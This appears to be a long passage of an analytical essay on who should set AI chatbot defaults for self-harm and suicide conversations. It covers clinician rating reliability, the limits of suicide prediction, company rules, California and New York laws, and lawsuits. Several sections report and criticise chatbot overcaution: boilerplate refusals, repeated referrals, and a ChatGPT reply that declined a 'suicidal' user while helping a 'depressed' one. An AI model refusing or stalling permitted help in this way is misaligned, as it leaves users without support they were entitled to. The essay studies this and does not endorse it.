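Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) reported much better agreement in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, a validation study of VERA-MH, which tests how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. Six clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations, with three clinicians assigned to each. They judged whether the chatbot noticed possible risk, asked about it directly, guided the user to human care, was supportive, and respected the limits of an AI. A 30-item form about specific behaviors led them to one of four ratings on each point: "best practice", a shortfall unlikely to hurt anyone, "high potential for harm", or not applicable.

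The clinicians' reliability was 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement among raters with the amount expected by chance. Two clinicians rating the same thing differed 17% of the time. With the same mix of ratings given at random, they would have differed about 72% of the time. Alpha is therefore about 1 − 0.17/0.72, or 0.76 (0.77 before rounding). Jafari and colleagues calculated an overall alpha of 0.15. For boundaries it was −0.20, meaning that the psychiatrists disagreed more than expected by chance. The gap between the studies is therefore wider than the difference between 0.77 and 0.27.

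The form probably explains part of the gap, because clinicians are more likely to agree on whether a chatbot named a crisis service than on how empathetic it was. The conversations also varied more, with simulated users ranging from no risk to immediate danger. Clear failures are easier to agree on, and nearly a quarter of all ratings were "high potential for harm".

Training may have helped too. The clinicians practiced beforehand and got general feedback after every 30 conversations. Their reliability fell from 0.81 after the first 30 to 0.77 by the end, so agreement did not grow with feedback, though the feedback may have prevented a larger decline. The number of raters explains little, because three people scored each item in both studies.

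All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company that developed VERA-MH. Bentley and colleagues warn that a shared culture and shared rules about managing risk may have inflated the clinicians' agreement. Jafari and colleagues, by contrast, picked psychiatrists with different backgrounds.

Some of the agreement also came from the rubric itself. A and C disagreed about whether a chatbot must remind users that it is an AI. Under VERA-MH's rubric, leaving out the reminder is suboptimal but has low potential for harm, so a clinician who follows the rubric has no reason to argue about it. Failing to give crisis resources when they are called for counts as high potential for harm. Someone who fears active rescue might reject that rule, but six clinicians could still apply it identically. Their agreement shows that the rubric is clear, but it doesn't show whether the rule is right.

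Even with the rubric, the most common disagreement was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", partly because a single item on the form could change the whole rating. At least one of the three clinicians dissented in about 25% of cases overall, but in 34% when the question was whether the chatbot had guided the user to human care, which is the subject of the dispute over referrals.

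No experiment has distinguished between these explanations. Researchers could start by having the three psychiatrists use Spring Health's form and Spring Health's clinicians use the eight scales.

### When percentages overstate agreement

Other projects report agreement as a plain percentage, which can make it seem stronger than it is. In *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated 151 simulated conversations about suicide, self-harm, domestic violence and substance misuse. Pairs of clinicians gave the same answer 89.4% of the time. On whether the chatbot showed sound clinical judgment, they agreed 98.2% of the time. But there was probably little to disagree about, since chatbots averaged 99.8 out of 100 on this part of the later benchmark. Two people who each said "yes" at random to 99% of the items would also agree 98% of the time.

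The clinicians agreed much less about how much danger the user was in. When they classified suicide risk as none, low, high or imminent, pairs of clinicians chose the same category only 65.7% of the time. Most disagreements were between neighboring categories, especially high and imminent. These disagreements can still matter a great deal, for example if a chatbot urges people to call emergency services only when the danger is imminent.

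OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practiced in 60 countries. More than 170 of them helped with OpenAI's work on mental health by writing ideal replies, rating the models' replies or advising on policy. When psychiatrists and psychologists judged whether replies were desirable, they agreed with each other 71–77% of the time, which OpenAI calls "fair" reliability.

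How good this agreement is depends on how many of the replies were desirable, which OpenAI does not report. If half were desirable, chance would produce 50% agreement, and the clinicians would score between 0.42 and 0.54 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If 80% were desirable, chance would produce 68% agreement, and they would score between 0.09 and 0.28, which is about as poor as the agreement among the psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study.

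| Source | Clinicians | What they judged | Agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jafari and colleagues | 3 psychiatrists with different backgrounds | Eight factors, scored from 1 to 5 | 0.15 | Yes |
| Bentley and colleagues | 6 from one company | Five kinds of behavior, four ratings | 0.77 | Yes |
| Vowels and colleagues | 6, including trainees | A detailed rubric | 89.4% | No |
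| OpenAI | Psychiatrists and psychologists | Desirable or undesirable | 71–77% | No |

For OpenAI's HealthBench, a broader test of health conversations, 262 physicians instead wrote criteria that a good reply should meet in each of 5,000 conversations, most of them specific to the conversation. This makes grading more concrete, but a physician who shares Expert B's outlook might write different criteria from one who shares Expert A's.

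Once clinicians have settled on a standard, an AI model can apply it to far more replies than they could read. The AI judge in K-Bench matched the clinicians' consensus on 94.2% of items, but it would reproduce any mistake in that consensus just as reliably. Vowels and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark measures whether a conversation fits the rubric, not whether anyone sought help or got better.

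### What clinicians know, and what they cannot predict

Clinicians could all agree and still be wrong, so the claim that they know what helps needs evidence beyond their agreement. Some treatments have good evidence. Saltz and Leibowicz describe dialectical behavior therapy, which teaches people to tolerate distress and manage intense emotions, as one of the best-supported ways to reduce self-injury and suicide attempts. A clinician can know that such a treatment lowers the number of attempts without knowing whose attempt it prevented.

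Predicting what a particular person will do is much harder. *Suicide risk assessment* (Teismann, Janssen and Heering, 2026) describes an analysis of 37 studies that sorted psychiatric patients by risk. Over about five years, 5.5% of the high-risk patients died by suicide, compared with 0.9% of the others. The sorting therefore had some predictive value, but about 95% of the high-risk patients did not die by suicide, and 44% of the patients who did had not been in the high-risk group.

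Predictions over short periods are even less useful, because fewer people die in a week than in a year. Teismann and colleagues illustrate this with patients who have just left a psychiatric hospital. They assume that an assessment flags 56% of those who will die by suicide and 21% of those who will not. About 484 of every 100,000 patients die by suicide within a year. The assessment flags 271 of them along with about 20,900 others, or 77 false alarms for each correct warning. Only about 57 die in the first week. The assessment flags 32 of them and nearly 21,000 others, or about 660 false alarms for each correct warning. For a single day, the estimate is at least 4,600 false alarms for each correct warning.

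A chatbot that tries to judge whether someone will die tonight is predicting over the shortest of these periods. Most of its users are also at much lower risk than recently discharged patients, so false alarms are even more common.

Clinicians have trouble predicting self-injury too. In one analysis that Teismann and colleagues describe, 70% of the patients who injured themselves after leaving the hospital had been judged not to be at risk. In *Comparison between clinician and machine learning prediction in a randomized controlled trial*, clinicians predicted whether patients would injure themselves after treatment for self-injury. They were right 63% of the time, while always guessing "no" would have been right about half the time. Clinicians also consider suicide hard to predict. In *The impact of patient death and suicide on mental health professionals*, 98% of respondents rated suicide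 among patients in specialist care as less than 60% predictable.

*Using Machine Learning Models to Improve Clinicians' Assessments of Suicide Risk* (Nonacs, 2025) describes a study of nearly 90,000 patients at 12 US hospitals. In a pair of outpatients where only one attempted suicide within 90 days, clinicians had usually rated that patient at higher risk. Their ratings scored 0.77 on this measure, where 0.5 is chance, but only 0.64 for hospital inpatients and 0.60 in emergency departments. A statistical model that used the details in the clinicians' own notes scored 0.87 for outpatients, so the clinicians had asked useful questions but had not made full use of the answers. Only 0.12% of outpatients attempted suicide within 90 days, so even with a good ranking, most of the people near the top would be false alarms.

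These limits are a problem for any chatbot that is frank with low-risk users and cautious with high-risk ones, because it would be sorting users by risk with less information than a clinician has. NICE tells even clinicians not to use low, medium and high risk categories to predict suicide or repeated self-harm, or to decide who gets treatment.

Teismann and colleagues propose that clinicians ask what is driving a crisis and what would help the person feel safer, questions that do not require a prediction. In an early study, inviting patients to tell the story of their crisis reduced suicidal thoughts more than a standardized risk assessment did. This gives some support to people who want chatbots to keep talking with people in crisis, though the listener in that study was human.

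### From a known patient to an unknown user

Much of what clinicians know also depends on their relationship with the patient. Saltz and Leibowicz note that a skilled therapist both validates a patient's pain and gently questions distorted thinking, and that the trust between them makes this possible. When patients need more help, the therapist can introduce them directly to the next provider, a practice known as a "warm handoff". Research on adolescents with depression and anxiety found warm handoffs significantly more effective than electronic referrals. A chatbot that gives the woman a phone number is closer to making an electronic referral, even if a clinician approved the wording.

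The same problem arose when NICE limited harm reduction to people already in ongoing care. Such guidance is about what a clinician should do with a particular patient, and may be right for that patient without being a good default for everyone who sends a similar message.

Clinicians who rate chatbot replies have to imagine the patient. As Expert B told Jafari and colleagues, "I might imagine a different person than you do." Two psychiatrists who would treat the same woman in the same way could still score a reply differently because one pictures a 14-year-old and the other a nurse in her thirties. Such disagreement comes from missing facts, so researchers could reduce it by describing the user, but a general-purpose chatbot would often still lack that description.

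Clinicians also learn mostly from people who come to them. Patients with long or severe problems take up more of a clinician's time, so the typical case looks worse than it is, an effect epidemiologists call the "clinician's illusion." Saltz and Leibowicz report that, by some counts, more than half of people with mental health conditions never seek treatment. Someone who asks a chatbot about a wound because she does not want to tell anyone may differ from the patients who shaped a clinician's intuitions.

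### Agreeing on effects without agreeing on the trade-off

Suppose better research solved all these problems, and every clinician agreed that a frank answer to the woman's message would harm 5% of the people who send it. People who accept that figure can still want opposite defaults, because they disagree about how harmful it is to turn someone away compared with giving a damaging answer.

Clinicians can help with part of that comparison by describing how an infected wound develops, how patients react to a refusal, and what happens to a family after a suicide. But clinical skill doesn't extend to deciding how much danger to one user is worth accepting so that another can get a candid answer. A psychiatrist's opinion on that deserves a hearing, as do the opinions of the woman and the bereaved parent.

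Clinicians make judgments like this in their own work. Teismann and colleagues discuss a precautionary approach to suicidal patients, in which a clinician acts on a serious threat even though nobody can measure its probability. The reason for acting is that doing nothing is unacceptable when a life may be at stake, and they explicitly call this a value judgment. Many people share that value, but someone who has been through an unwanted police visit may accept the clinician's description of the danger and still think acting was wrong.

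Clinicians' aims can also differ from those of the people affected because a clinician may face an investigation after a patient's death, but is much less likely to face one when a patient feels dismissed and stops talking. In the survey on patient death and suicide, 69% of respondents thought a policy of zero suicides was unachievable, and the researchers worried that such a policy encourages blame and defensive practice. These pressures could make clinicians favor caution even where they doubt it helps. The professionals in Tang and colleagues' study rated refusals somewhat more favorably than users did, though the sample was small.

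Bereaved parents may have the opposite complaint, that clinicians give privacy too much weight, if a therapist respected their adult daughter's wish to keep her family uninformed and she later died.

### The challenge from former patients

Some former psychiatric patients reject deference to clinicians altogether. Since the early 1970s, people who call themselves psychiatric survivors have campaigned against forced treatment and for services that patients run themselves. Judi Chamberlin, who was a patient in the 1960s, argued for such services in *On Our Own* (1978). Disability advocates make a related demand with the slogan "Nothing about us without us".

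Part of their argument is that patients know what restraint, a welfare check or a refusal feels like and what they did afterward, but professionals may dismiss this knowledge as a symptom. The earlier puzzle about referrals is an example. When people with recent suicidal thoughts show less enthusiasm for crisis lines, a clinician can call it help negation, and then nothing those people say could count as evidence against the referral.

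The other part concerns rights, and it would apply even if clinicians were always correct about effects. In 2014, the United Nations committee that oversees the disability rights convention said that decisions for adults with disabilities should follow the best interpretation of their will and preferences, rather than what others consider their "best interests". Many psychiatrists object that this could leave people without protection in a crisis. The principle would favor having a chatbot follow the instructions the woman wrote when she was well, rather than a general rule that clinicians wrote for people like her.

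Critics can point to cases where the professional consensus was wrong. In 1952, the American Psychiatric Association listed homosexuality as a mental disorder in the first edition of its diagnostic manual. Psychiatrists had based their views largely on gay people who were in treatment or in prison. In 1957, the psychologist Evelyn Hooker published a study of 30 gay and 30 heterosexual men, none of whom were in treatment. Experts who examined the men's psychological tests could not tell the two groups apart.

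The diagnosis remained in the manual for another 16 years. Gay activists began disrupting the association's meetings in 1970, and in 1972 a gay psychiatrist, John Fryer, addressed its members in a mask because he feared for his career. In December 1973, the association's board voted to remove the diagnosis. Opponents forced a referendum, and 58% of the members who voted supported the board. A narrower diagnosis, for people distressed by their homosexuality, remained in the manual until 1987.

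This history shows how a profession can mistake a shared value for a medical finding, and how a skewed sample of patients can make the mistake hard to notice. Much of the pressure for change came from people whom the profession had classified as ill, which is a reason to be wary of panels made up only of clinicians. But the history doesn't show that today's clinicians are wrong about self-harm. Unlike homosexuality, self-harm can cause wounds that become infected whatever society thinks of them, and it is linked to later suicide.

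Similarly, Jafari and colleagues write that patients, caregivers, peer supporters and community health workers may judge AI replies by different standards, and that relying only on clinicians gives one group the power to define the correct response. They expect including these other groups to increase disagreement. Former patients do not all agree either, and those who join a movement may hold different views from those who were grateful for their treatment.

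### In defense of consensus

Defenders of clinical authority can draw the opposite lesson from the same history. The association did change its manual, partly because Hooker and others had published evidence that its members could check. A profession with journals, guidelines and public disputes has ways to discover its mistakes.

The profession can be slow to correct its errors. Teismann and colleagues note that researchers have warned since the 1950s that suicide is unpredictable, with little effect on much of clinical practice. Guidelines are only now starting to advise against risk categories. A chatbot trained on an outdated consensus could also spread an error faster than a textbook would, although a company can retrain a model more easily than a profession can change its habits.

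The alternatives to clinicians may be less accountable. A licensed clinician has a duty of care and can lose the license for violating it. NICE publishes the evidence behind its recommendations, and it declined to recommend safer self-harm or substitutes when its committee did not think the case was strong enough. Neither an advocacy group nor a product manager who adjusts a default to keep users satisfied has comparable obligations. A company that ignored clinicians because they disagree about some things might also ignore their advice on wound infections, which they know far more about than most people.

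But that accountability applies mainly to clinicians treating patients. A psychiatrist who scores replies for an AI company is not treating the people who will read them, and those people cannot find out which psychiatrist influenced the answer they got. A published rubric such as VERA-MH's helps, because anyone can read it and object to a rule. Vowels and colleagues keep the full wording of K-Bench's rubric private so that developers cannot train their models to pass the test. This is sensible, but it also prevents bereaved parents and people who self-injure from checking what the benchmark rewards.

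Jafari and colleagues want companies to keep using clinicians but to be more open about how the clinicians disagree. They recommend reporting reliability for each factor, asking clinicians to state their outlook before they start rating, and keeping the range of scores instead of only the average. A service with a known purpose could then give more weight to clinicians whose outlook fits that purpose. The harm-reduction charity, for example, might favor clinicians who think like Expert B.

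They also suggest that a chatbot should behave more conservatively, or bring in a human reviewer, when experts disagree. This favors caution in every dispute that clinicians cannot resolve, so it is less neutral than it sounds. If two psychiatrists thought the woman should get advice on her wound and one thought she should not, the rule would favor withholding it. A company could instead treat the disagreement as a reason to let her decide, and we cannot tell from the psychiatrists' scores which tie-breaker is right.

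## Who sets the default today: companies, legislatures and courts

When clinicians disagree, the company that makes the chatbot today usually chooses the default. A few legislatures have begun to restrict that choice, and bereaved families and state governments are asking courts to impose penalties for some of the results.

### What the companies have written down

OpenAI publishes its rules for model behavior in the Model Spec. The October 2025 version treats self-harm partly as a fixed limit and partly as a default. Under the fixed limit, the assistant "must not encourage or enable self-harm" and must always advise someone in imminent danger to get immediate help. Under the default, the assistant should acknowledge a distressed person's feelings, gently suggest further support when appropriate, and "never change or quit the conversation". Users can change the default by asking.

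In one of OpenAI's sample exchanges, a user writes that they might kill themselves. OpenAI marks it as a violation to refuse by saying "I don't feel comfortable talking about this." It also marks as a violation a reply that only refers the user elsewhere, by saying that the assistant is not a therapist, that the user should find one, and that a crisis line is available in the meantime.

Rules at three levels would apply to the woman who asked about her wound. The rule on self-harm is fixed. A business can change the guidance on medical questions, which is to inform people without giving definitive advice. The woman can change how often the assistant suggests further support. But people disagree about whether telling her how to clean a wound "enables" self-harm, and none of these rules settles that. OpenAI has revised the document several times since then, but Mowshowitz found after the October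 2026 revision that the ranking of instructions had hardly changed.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude has no matching fixed limit. Its few absolute prohibitions cover things like biological weapons and sexual material involving children, and Anthropic leaves self-harm to Claude's judgment. When a legal activity endangers only the person asking, Anthropic wants Claude to weigh that person's welfare against their autonomy and generally lean toward autonomy. That seems to favor answering the woman, although Anthropic may not have been thinking of someone in distress. Businesses can loosen or tighten many of Claude's defaults, but Claude should still point users to emergency services or basic safety information when a life is at risk.

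A reply is easier to check against OpenAI's rule than against Anthropic's principle. Anthropic's principle can handle cases nobody foresaw, but a bereaved parent who reads the constitution cannot tell what Claude would have said to their child.

Other companies differ more. Saltz and Leibowicz compared public policies as of February 2026. Google's policy was that Gemini should show crisis resources instead of continuing the conversation when a message was very likely to concern suicide or self-harm. Meta offered developers a classifier for such content and let them decide whether to use it. DeepSeek's terms of use did not mention the subject.

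To Saltz and Leibowicz's knowledge, none of the companies contacted the police over self-harm or put users directly in touch with a human helper. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement, out of respect for users' privacy. People who fear a police visit thus had the default they wanted, though the companies could change it.

Company employees write these documents. OpenAI says that any employee can propose changes to the Model Spec, that dozens of people have contributed text, and that a group from several departments approves the final version. The legal and communications departments are among those that give input. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, pilot studies with about 1,000 people informed some of the changes in February 2025, and the American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft of the OpenAI principles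 for teenagers. The philosopher Amanda Askell is the main author of Anthropic's constitution, and the company also sought comments from outside experts and Claude models. At both companies, people who self-injure and bereaved families can comment but have no vote.

### From refusing to staying in the conversation

OpenAI's default used to be quite different. For *The Goldilocks Zone* (2025), Van Meter, Wheaton and colleagues entered ten searches related to suicide, three times each, into five AI tools between February and May 2024. Some of the searches came from people later hospitalized for suicidal thoughts or behavior. Three of the tools, ChatGPT 3.5, GPT-4 and a version of GPT-4 for health care institutions, typically replied that they were sorry but could not provide the help the person needed, and suggested talking to someone who could. None of their 90 replies gave a crisis line's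 number. Gemini's default was almost the opposite. It gave a number in 29 of its 30 replies, but only six had an empathetic tone.

OpenAI published the first draft of the Model Spec on May 8, 2024, according to its *Introducing the Model Spec*. In that draft, OpenAI already wanted the assistant to let people feel heard and not to change or quit the conversation. The table shows how the published rules changed after that, based on the dated versions and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

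| Version | Guidance on suicide and self-harm |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | Let users feel heard, offer crisis resources, and stay in the conversation. A separate rule forbids enabling self-harm. |
| February 2025 | Both parts remain. Only the guidance on supportive conversation is open to change by users. |
| September 2025 | A new style of refusal aims for more helpful and transparent replies near safety limits. |
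| October 2025 | The self-harm rule also covers delusions, mania and indirect signs of risk. A new fixed rule discourages emotional reliance on the assistant. |
| December 2025 | For teenagers, the assistant should involve trusted adults and refuse to help conceal harm. |

These changes altered the conversation around a refusal, but OpenAI did not adopt a frank default. Every version of its rules forbids helping with self-harm, and in August 2026 a spokesperson told Chatterjee that ChatGPT is trained to refuse requests for harmful information. A user who asked about methods in early 2024 would probably have got a brief apology. Under the later rules, the same user should get a refusal, a crisis line and an offer to keep talking.

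OpenAI usually writes the Model Spec to describe behavior it expects within about three months, so the dates in the table are only approximate dates for changes in ChatGPT's behavior.

### What statutes require

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, applies to companion chatbots. It defines these as AI systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. The definition excludes bots used only for customer service or similar business tasks. It is debatable whether it covers general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, since many people use them for companionship even though their makers sell them for other purposes.

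The law has four main requirements that bear on self-harm:

- An operator must have a protocol for preventing its chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must publish details of it.
- The protocol must include a notice referring users to a crisis service when they express suicidal thoughts or self-harm.
- When an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that they are talking to an AI.
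- From July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they issued.

Someone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is more.

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. It requires companies to have a way to detect suicidal thoughts and self-harm and refer users to a crisis service. Companies must also regularly remind users that they are not talking to a human. The state's attorney general enforces the law.

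These laws turn one group's preference into a legal minimum. If the woman with the wound used a covered companion app in California, the app should refer her to a crisis service when she mentioned her self-injury, even though she is not suicidal. She could not turn these referrals off, and neither could a user who had experienced an unwanted police visit or a harm-reduction charity whose clients had all asked for fewer referrals.

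Both laws require a referral, but neither specifies how many times the chatbot must repeat it after the user declines. A chatbot that refers the user once and then keeps talking seems to comply, as does one that repeats the referral ten times. The legislatures have therefore settled only the part of the dispute over referrals that people most agreed on.

The effect on information about self-injury could be larger. SB 243 does not specify whether wound-care advice counts as self-harm "content". The operator's lawyers might reasonably advise against giving it, because under the law an injured user can sue over a missing safeguard but has no similar claim over an unnecessary refusal. The annual reports have the same bias, because they will show how many referrals a company issued but not how many people called, stopped talking or went without help for an infection.

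Techdirt's *We Need A More Serious Discussion About Suicide And AI Chatbots* objects that laws like California's force companion chatbots to break character. It cites the chief executive of Nomi, a companion app, who says that users accept help more readily from a character they trust and could ignore it if the character's voice suddenly changes. He also says that Nomi refers users to crisis resources when needed. The conflict with the law may be smaller than the article suggests, because an operator could show the required notice in a banner outside the character's reply. Nobody has tested whether that preserves the user's trust.

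Several states regulate AI therapy separately. Since August 2025, Illinois has prohibited companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional provides it, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Nevada bars companies from claiming that their AI can provide professional mental health care. Utah permits mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are not human, and restricts what companies can do with users' data.

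In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission used its investigative power to order seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they test companion chatbots and limit harm to children. The order did not set a default for how the chatbots should behave.

In the United Kingdom, the Online Safety Act requires services to keep children away from content that encourages, promotes or gives instructions for suicide or self-injury. This wording leaves more room for advice on caring for an existing wound than the term "self-harm content" would. The Act covers search services and services on which users share content with one another. Under the regulator Ofcom's November 2024 explanation of how the Act applied to AI, a chatbot that offered neither search nor sharing between users could fall outside it. The Act also made it a crime to encourage or assist another person's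 serious self-harm, but only if the person doing so intends that result.

Partnership on AI says one of the industry's challenges is that mandates in different places "may contradict each other, or be unsupported by evidence". Contradictions could arise, for example, when a chatbot guides a suicidal user through a coping exercise. Clinicians may consider this better than giving the user a phone number, but a regulator in Illinois could see it as unlicensed therapy. A company that wants one product for every state can reduce its legal risk by making the reply shorter, so conflicting rules tend to favor caution even if no legislature intended that.

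The second complaint also has some merit. Crisis lines appear to help people who use them, but there is little evidence that showing the number leads many people to call. Legislators can answer that a notice imposes little burden and that waiting for trials can also do harm. This argument is a fair defense of requiring one referral, but it would be weaker for a law that required a chatbot to repeat the referral or stop talking, since either might do harm.

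### What the lawsuits allege

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California court in August 2025, after the death of their son Adam. In an amended complaint that October, they claimed that the company had deliberately relaxed its safeguards. They allege that from 2022 into 2024 OpenAI had ChatGPT decline questions about suicide and self-harm, with replies such as "I can't answer that", but that by May 2024 the company's guidance was for ChatGPT to engage with them instead. They also allege that OpenAI relaxed its safeguards again in February 2025, when it moved the subject from its list of prohibited content to its guidance on risky situations.

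The published rules support part of this account. Under the May 2024 draft, the assistant should stay in the conversation, and in the replies that Van Meter and colleagues collected that spring, the chatbot mostly declined. However, OpenAI's February 2025 text still prohibits the assistant from encouraging or enabling self-harm, and that rule takes priority over any user or business request. The documents cannot show what OpenAI's executives intended or whether the changes affected what ChatGPT told Adam Raine.

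OpenAI denied the allegations, according to *OpenAI vows to put teen safety first on ChatGPT*. In its November 2025 answer to the court, the company attributed the harm to misuse of ChatGPT, including getting around its safety measures, and said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

If that count is right, the two sides are describing different parts of the same conversations. A parent can ask why a system that recommended help 100 times kept responding as it did. Someone who doubts the value of repeated referrals can cite the same number. But using the count as a legal defense gives companies a reason to make sure their records contain many referrals, whether or not the later ones help anyone.

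In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother's suit against Character.AI over her 14-year-old son's suicide go ahead on most of its claims. The judge declined to hold, at that stage, that a chatbot's output is speech protected by the First Amendment, and allowed claims that treat the app as a defective product. The ruling did not decide whether the chatbot had caused the death. In January 2026 Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle that suit and several others. The terms are not public, so other companies cannot learn from them which default would have been acceptable.

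States are now suing OpenAI, as families have. Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) that eight state attorneys general sued the company on October 14, following Florida's suit in June. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot assisted suicide or failed to discourage it. OpenAI says that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry.

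The states' suits could shape defaults more directly than a family's, because a family mainly seeks compensation, while states often settle such cases in exchange for changes to a product. Nine attorneys general could therefore negotiate a default for everyone who uses ChatGPT, including people in the other 41 states. But part of their complaint concerns how OpenAI described ChatGPT, and the company could address that part by promising less instead of changing the product.

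The families in court do not represent all bereaved families. The parents of the 29-year-old woman in Chatterjee's report chose not to sue. Her mother, a journalist, has written about her daughter's death and urged the industry to change. The suits also don't include people harmed by an AI's refusal to help, who would find it much harder to sue.

### Why liability favors caution

The law generally makes it easier to sue over dangerous help than over the absence of help. If someone dies after a chatbot gives a frank answer, lawyers can show a jury that answer in the chat record. But when a chatbot turns someone away and they later get an infection or stop asking for help, the record ends with a polite refusal, and it is hard to prove what a better reply would have changed.

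In the earlier example with 1,000 messages, frankness did 5,000 units of harm and caution did 9,500. Suppose the company expects to pay for 10% of the harm from frank answers but only 0.5% of the harm from cautious ones. Frankness would then cost the company 500 units and caution 47.5, so it would save money by choosing the default that does almost twice as much harm.

In general, if the company pays for a share a of the harm from frankness and a share b of the harm from caution, frankness is cheaper for it only when

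p/(1 − p) < bC/(aF).

With these numbers, the company would choose frankness only if frankness harmed fewer than about 0.5% of askers. If the company counted everyone's harm, the threshold would be about 9%.

Van Meter and colleagues describe the same conflict as one between risk to the user and risk to the institution, and argue that boilerplate replies put corporate liability ahead of public health. In one example, ChatGPT gave a detailed plan based on established therapy to a user who felt depressed and asked how to think more positively. When the researchers changed "depressed" to "suicidal", ChatGPT said that it was not equipped to help, even though it gave good advice to someone who asked how to help a suicidal person.

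Van Meter and colleagues also contrast chatbots with search engines. Section 230, a US law, protects online platforms from most liability for what other people post, so a search engine can link to a harmful page at little legal risk. They think that AI companies lack this protection because their products create the text themselves. All eight harmful replies in their test came from Bing Copilot, the tool most like a search engine, and the harm was mostly in the links it supplied.

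But the study cannot show why the companies chose these defaults. Three of the five tools never gave a crisis line's number, though doing so would have been about the easiest legal protection available, and Van Meter and colleagues suspect an oversight. Caution can also come from concern for users, or from doubt that the models of early 2024 could safely say more. OpenAI's own Model Spec is better evidence that legal risk plays some part. Its overview names three goals, one of which is to maintain OpenAI's "license to operate" by protecting it from legal and reputational harm.

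Techdirt argues that a company can also be sued for refusing to respond, or for falling back on generic resources, if the user comes to harm. A commenter with first-aid training objected that such training recommends declining to go beyond one's competence and referring the person onward. Someone replied that a suit over a refusal would probably fail, but might survive long enough to force a small company to settle. Even so, such suits would need to become much more common to balance the incentive to refuse.

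### Why newer models may still keep talking

Nepal and colleagues found that newer chatbots were less insistent about referrals than older ones in all five model lines they could compare. If liability were the main influence, chatbots should have become more insistent as the lawsuits accumulated. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, almost a year after the Raines sued, and the newer GPT-6 Sol was less than half as likely as GPT-5.6 Sol to still be referring the user after ten refusals.

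The finding is a problem for the simplest version of the liability argument, but not for a narrower one. Nearly every first reply in that test contained a referral, which already gives a company something to show a court, and a tenth referral may add little legal protection. Liability may push companies to refuse dangerous details and mention a crisis line at least once, but have little influence on the rest of the conversation.

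The evidence from questions about suicide is also mixed. Between the 2025 and 2026 tests described earlier, ChatGPT's app became much less likely to answer high-risk questions directly, which fits the liability argument. But Gemini's app became much more likely to do so under the same laws. Companies evidently still have considerable freedom, or do not fully control what their models do.

Commercial interests may explain some of the rest. Saltz and Leibowicz warn that product teams can face goals that may conflict with safety, such as keeping a conversation going or being liked by the user. A person who keeps getting referrals may switch to another chatbot. In the numerical example, suppose the company also loses one unit of future income for each of the 950 people poorly served by caution. It then loses about 998 units by being cautious and 500 by being frank, so it prefers frankness. Its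 threshold rises from 0.5% to about 9.5%, which is close to the threshold based on everyone's harm, but only by coincidence. If each lost customer is worth three units, the threshold rises to about 23%, and the company would give frank answers even in many cases where they do more harm than good.

OpenAI says it intends to optimize replies for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time spent that does the user no good. heise online's *ChatGPT* reports a similar assurance from October 2025 and contrasts it with social media companies funded by advertising. That contrast has since weakened, because OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026, though it said it would keep them away from conversations about mental health. Subscriptions create a different incentive. A long conversation uses computing power that the company pays for, so it gains more when a user renews than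 when a user talks for hours.

A company's legal risk comes mostly from dangerous details in a reply, while its commercial risk is that users may leave because they feel dismissed. It can reduce both risks by withholding the details, giving a crisis line once and offering to keep talking. ChatGPT now does something close to this. Some clinicians recommend a similar approach, and many users in crisis say they want one, so we can't infer the company's motive from the behavior alone.

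This compromise suits a user who wants company and does not mind being given a phone number. It does less for the woman with the wound if the company's lawyers count wound care among the dangerous details, or for a parent who fears that the conversation is replacing one with a person.

An experiment could separate the motives more easily if companies published what happens after each kind of reply, but liability also discourages that. Saltz and Leibowicz report that legal sensitivity and competition limit what the labs share with one another. The Raines built part of their case on OpenAI's published rules. If a company publishes nothing about self-harm, a grieving family has less to quote in court, but the public also has less to object to beforehand.

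## Who should settle the dispute, and by what procedure

A company sets its chatbot's default mainly because it controls the chatbot, but that control doesn't establish who ought to decide. The woman with the wound, a bereaved parent and an elected legislator could each claim, with good reason, a right to decide how a chatbot answers her message.

The philosopher Iason Gabriel argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) that AI designers should look for principles that people with different moral views can accept as fair, rather than wait for everyone to agree about morality. He discusses three ways to find them: identifying what existing views share, asking what people would choose if they did not know their own place in society, and combining people's actual views through voting or discussion.

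Existing views do overlap, since hardly anyone wants a chatbot to encourage suicide, but the overlap falls well short of covering wound care. The second approach asks people to choose a default without knowing whether they will be the woman, a 14-year-old with the same question or a parent. One person might protect whoever would fare worst, while another might accept a small chance of disaster in return for a good chance of useful help, so they would still disagree for much the same reason as before.

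If real people are to settle the dispute by vote or discussion, someone has to decide who takes part. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer et al., 2024) separates the question of whose feedback to collect from the question of how to combine it. Voting theory mostly addresses how to combine votes and takes the list of voters as given.

### Four claims to authority

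One answer is that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. The political theorist Robert Goodin showed in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that this principle is hard to apply, because who is affected depends on what the group decides, and that depends on who is in the group. For example, a chatbot that gives frank advice by default affects people who misuse the advice, and their families, while one that is cautious by default affects the people it turns away. To avoid this circularity, Goodin would include everyone whom any possible decision might affect. He accepts that this could give nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly everything.

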